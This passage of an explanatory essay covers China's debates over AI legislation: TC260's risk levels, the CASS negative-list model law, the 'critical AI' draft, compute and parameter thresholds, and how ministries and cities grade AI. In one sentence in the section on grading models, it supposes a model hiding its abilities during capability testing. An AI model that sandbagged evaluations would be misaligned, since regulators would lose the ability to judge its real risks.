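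The difference in grading has also shrunk since TC260 introduced its five risk levels in 2025. If regulators attach duties to those levels, China will have the kind of graded supervision that Yin associated with the West. The EU has delayed its high-risk duties and narrowed some of them. Law-firm comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are therefore out of date if they say that China has no risk levels or that the EU's duties for hiring tools start in August 2026.

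## What do Chinese scholars and officials disagree about?

In 2024, drafters of two rival AI laws and several other scholars debated AI legislation in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors noted that most academics now favoured speeding up legislation, but that its aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute. All of these disputes affect tiered and categorized supervision, because a national law could give it legal force, leave it as a slogan, or let ministries and cities decide.

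### Should a national law contain a general risk scale?

The best argument for a general scale, which would set duties by level of risk across the whole economy, is that it would leave fewer gaps. China now adds categories one harm at a time, so an internal CV-screening tool has no AI-specific duties while a companion app has several sets. Under a general scale, a new product would have a risk level on the day it launched, even if no ministry had anticipated it.

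Wang Yi, of the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), makes a similar complaint in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). China's AI rules are scattered across different areas of law, and Wang argues that without a common purpose they leave some things unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang proposes a single AI law that aims to build trust, with tiered and categorized supervision as one of its principles. But the Interim Measures have contained that principle since 2023 without defining any levels. Repeating it in a statute would give it higher legal rank but change little for companies, unless the law also defined the levels or required someone to define them.

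Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same institute, would regulate field by field first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. In an interview with the newspaper *Legal Daily*, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi said that China already had plenty of practice with "small, fast and agile" rules and that they had dealt with real problems. Zhi also warned that AI varies so much between industries that a comprehensive law might cover everything only by stating empty principles. This worry is serious, because a single article on human oversight that had to fit crop-spraying drones, exam marking and loan decisions could hardly require more than "adequate" oversight. Zhi added that court cases and local experiments would provide material for a national law later.

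Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped lead one of the scholars' drafts, describes the same pattern with some approval in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Zhang writes that China's approach stands out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, and that regulators stepped in when particular uses of AI began to cause public concern.

It is hard to know when to stop waiting and pass a comprehensive law. Zhi thinks the right time depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and what the existing rules are and how they work in practice. AI may well change too fast for anyone to understand how it develops. Several experts interviewed for *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the *Procuratorate Daily* (检察日报), brought up the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easy to control while its risks are still hard to foresee, but hard to control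 by the time they are clear. The article also warns that when each ministry legislates only for its own area, risks that cross sectors fall into a "governance gap". But it reports that scholars do not expect a single law covering everything to be passed in one step.

Wang and Zhi disagree less than they appear to, since both want a unified law eventually. Zhi told *Legal Daily* that algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment should in time move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law.

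Other scholars take positions in between. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, in *人工智能立法* (2024), recommend a law with a general part and specific parts, and supervision that varies by scenario. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told *Legal Daily* that the law should concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must respect, who decides what, and by what procedure. For grading, such a law could specify who sets the levels, how often they are revised and how a company can challenge its grade, without defining the levels itself. This seems the most workable of these proposals, because legislators would not have to predict which uses of AI will be dangerous in ten years, and companies would at least know whose grading applied to them.

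Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian, political scientists at CASS and its university, raise a more basic objection in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025), which is that grading itself works badly. Two services with the same grade may work in very different ways, and a service can drift from low to high risk faster than regulators can regrade it. Providers can also learn from the labels what to avoid, so a company can drop the keyword or step that would trigger stricter supervision and carry on much as before.

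But rules by scenario have the same weakness. A company could call a companion app a study aid to try to avoid the companion rules. A grade based on likely harm is probably harder to escape by renaming the product, but the regulator then needs evidence of that harm.

### How many tiers are needed?

TC260's draft standard has five levels. The two best-known scholars' drafts make do with roughly two, which they define differently.

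The CASS draft relies on a negative list. China already uses such lists for foreign investment. The government lists the industries that are closed or restricted, and treats foreign investors in other industries much like domestic ones. A CASS team applied the idea to AI in August 2023 in its *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in English from DigiChina. Activities on the list would need a permit, and the rest would only require filing. The draft also provided for a National AI Office, which Webster (2023), in *Forum*, describes as a way to prevent regulatory fragmentation. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), it again combines a negative list with filing, and its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company.

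The name makes the system sound more lenient than it is. The provider of an unlisted AI service would still have to file, while a foreign investor in an unlisted industry needs no special permission. If regulators read the filing duty broadly, it might cover even a restaurant's booking assistant.

Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and other scholars wrote the other draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, published in March 2024. It singles out "critical AI" (关键人工智能) for special supervision. The term covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks; AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity; and foundation models, the large general models that others build on, once their computing power, parameters or scale of use reach a certain level.

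| | CASS model law | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | Activities on a negative list | "Critical AI" |
| How AI enters it | The national AI authority lists the activity | The AI meets a definition in the law |
| Consequence | A permit before the activity starts | Special duties and supervision |
| Everything else | Filing | The law's general duties |
| Large general models | Social responsibility reports (2023 version) | Critical above a certain level |

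A list is easier for companies to use, because an activity is either on it or not, and the authority can add an entry without waiting for the legislature. But it could also lengthen the list whenever it became worried, and a permit is a heavy burden. The definition of critical AI limits regulators more but leaves more room for argument. A program that ranks applicants for social housing surely affects their lives, but lawyers could argue at length over whether the effect is "major".

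The advantage of two tiers is that a company has only one question to answer, and the answer changes what it must do. Five levels are useful in law only if regulators can think of five different sets of duties, and so far TC260's levels carry none. The drawback of two tiers is that a product just below the line is treated the same as a harmless one, so its maker has a strong incentive to stay just below. More levels would make each step smaller, but five levels would create four boundaries to argue over instead of one, and Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian already regard the boundaries as the weak point.

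Three tiers might be a fair compromise for a first law: permits for a few uses, assessments for others, and ordinary law for the rest. Regulators could still use a finer scale internally to decide whom to inspect first.

Companies seem to mind the number of procedures more than the number of tiers. Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes launched another expert draft on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles, down from 174 after five rounds of revision, according to Red Star News (红星新闻). Scholars interviewed by the news outlet Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (Yi and Shan, 2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch, and burdens on small firms. A companion app, for example, may need a filing, a security assessment and an ethics review under three different sets of rules. A new risk scale would add to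 this burden if it came on top of the existing procedures, but would reduce it if a single grade decided which procedures applied.

Requiring fewer procedures before launch also means relying more on penalties afterwards. Penalties are a reasonable way to deal with bad film recommendations, but a poor way to deal with a triage assistant that sends heart-attack patients home, because a fine can't reverse the deaths that result.

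The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia, whom Red Star News interviewed about the Zhejiang draft, questions whether lists of risks are the right starting point. Sun says AI's risks may come from a mismatch between capability, intelligence and task, and that restriction alone is not the answer. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), develops the same idea. It splits 智能, the Chinese word for intelligence in "artificial intelligence", into 智 (intelligence) and 能 (capability), and traces many of AI's risks to a poor match between them. It also warns that a law built around a list of risks may treat all AI as one thing and be driven by anxiety.

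The idea explains some cases well. An agent that can empty a bank account in a second but cannot recognise an obvious fraud is a bad match for paying bills, and giving it less power or more supervision would help. The idea is much harder to use as a legal test, because someone would have to measure the match before launch, and a company would want to know in advance what counted as a failure. If regulators wrote down those criteria, they might well end up with a graded list again.

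### Should regulators grade the model, the application or the agent?

TC260's draft grades applications, and the 2026 city and provincial bills also focus on the risk of the application. This works well for a product with one purpose but less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer finishes training the model before anyone has decided what most of its uses will be.

Within a month of a language model's release, other firms might turn it into a recipe app, a tutor and an assistant for chemical engineers. If regulators grade the model by its most dangerous use, nearly every capable model will be at the top of the scale. Grading it by its typical use would miss the user who asks for help with a nerve agent. If regulators grade only the three applications, each firm has to deal with the same flaw in the underlying model, and they may all be unable to fix it.

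This is the best argument for grading models as well. Grading models puts the duty on the developer, who can test the model once and correct it for everyone downstream. A model-based grade would also cover models used only internally, as would the capability threshold that TC260 proposed in 2024.

The 2024 scholars' draft moves in this direction with its third kind of critical AI. Its measures are easy to state, but they can give conflicting answers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text:

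training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Many recent models use only some of them for any given token, and only those count as active. Take two invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 30 billion |
| Training computation | 1.8 × 10^25 operations | 2.7 × 10^24 operations |

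Model B has five times as many parameters as Model A but needed less than a sixth of the computation. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover only B, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover only A. Neither number measures which model is more dangerous. The choice of threshold matters in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released open models with around a trillion parameters (IT之家, 2026, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*).

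Thresholds of this kind also miss improvements made after training. A developer can improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, or get better results from a model by letting it spend much longer on each question. A small program that decides who gets a kidney transplant needs close supervision however little computing power went into it. Testing what a model can do would be a better guide than its size, provided the model did not hide its abilities. It would probably be best to use a size threshold to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

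Agents are also difficult to grade because their risk depends on what their owners let them do, as with the shop assistant that gained the power to pay refunds. Regulators would therefore have to grade agents by what they may do without asking, how much money they can move, and whether anyone can undo their actions. But these permissions can change several times a day, and requiring a new filing each time would be impractical. One solution would be to assess an agent once for a maximum set of permissions, and again only if its owner wanted to exceed it.

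These three approaches can be combined. The definition of critical AI already covers both dangerous uses and large models, which makes it a better starting point than a scale based only on applications. An agent with wide powers would count as critical AI if it ran part of a power grid or seriously affected someone's freedom, but the definition does not mention permissions.

### Can ministries and cities grade consistently?

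The education sector has the principle but no common scale for applying it. Guo and Feng found that most local policies gave schools only general directions, and that the education, internet and market regulators had no clear division of responsibility for AI products. An essay-marking app, for example, could concern all three. The education authorities would care whether its marks were fair, the internet regulator whether it collected too much data about children, and the market regulator whether advertising it as a "score-raising miracle" was justified. Most schools have no specialists who could judge these questions.

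Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian see the same problem in the Interim Measures, which do not define each ministry's powers. They expect many regulators to take on the easy problems and hesitate over contested ones, so that some services face too much supervision and others escape it. They suggest a specialised body for generative AI and similar technologies, partly modelled on the EU's AI Office. A central body could stop two ministries from giving the same product different grades. But it would know less about classrooms than the education ministry and less about medicine than the drug regulator, so the ministries would still need to do much of the grading.

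Guo and Feng want a national catalogue that sets permitted uses, entry conditions and intensity of supervision for each risk level. One of their models is Singapore, where the education ministry supplies AI tools through a single platform, approves outside tools one by one, and sorts uses into prohibited, restricted and encouraged. They also want supervision to reflect the product's risk, the pupils' stage of schooling and regional differences. Grading by risk and stage of schooling makes sense, since a seven-year-old needs more protection than a seventeen-year-old. Grading by region could easily bring back the uneven standards they complain about. It would be safer to keep the grades national and let regions differ in how much help they give schools to meet them.

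Local officials have a reasonable defence of the variety in local rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Outlook* (瞭望), presents the local bills as trials for a national law. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's planning commission, told the magazine that the type and level of supervision should depend on the application scenario, the degree of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should change over time. Dong said that leaving the details open allows more precise lists and standards to be added later. The law scholar Wen Yuheng pointed out that different places had arrived at similar rules, and took this as a sign of a local consensus that national legislators could use.

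If Hangzhou tries assessing an application before launch and another city tries relying on disclosure, a national legislator could compare the results to find out which method prevented more harm. But two cities that both grade by scenario can still grade the same essay-marking app differently, and a company that sells it in both has to satisfy each of them. Experts and local legislators interviewed by *Outlook* accepted that some matters need national rules, including liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions.

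### Where did national legislation stand in late 2026?

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, published their legislative plans for the year. *Legal Daily* reported that the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The Standing Committee listed AI among the projects that still needed research and drafting, which it would deliberate on as circumstances allowed.

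The state planning commission discussed the subject again at a press conference on 31 July. IT之家 reported in its headline that the commission would speed up the AI Law, but the remarks it quoted were about monitoring risks, giving early warnings and responding to emergencies.

The commission was more specific on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that the government would review China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (Qin, 2026). Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Officials thus plan to pursue a general law and narrower ones at the same time. In the remarks Caixin reported, Wang did not mention risk levels, permits or critical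 AI.

China still had no national AI law, but by mid-October local bills had reached their first reading in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen, and Guangzhou's was about to go to its third. Several more places may therefore have binding rules on AI risk before the national legislature debates a bill.
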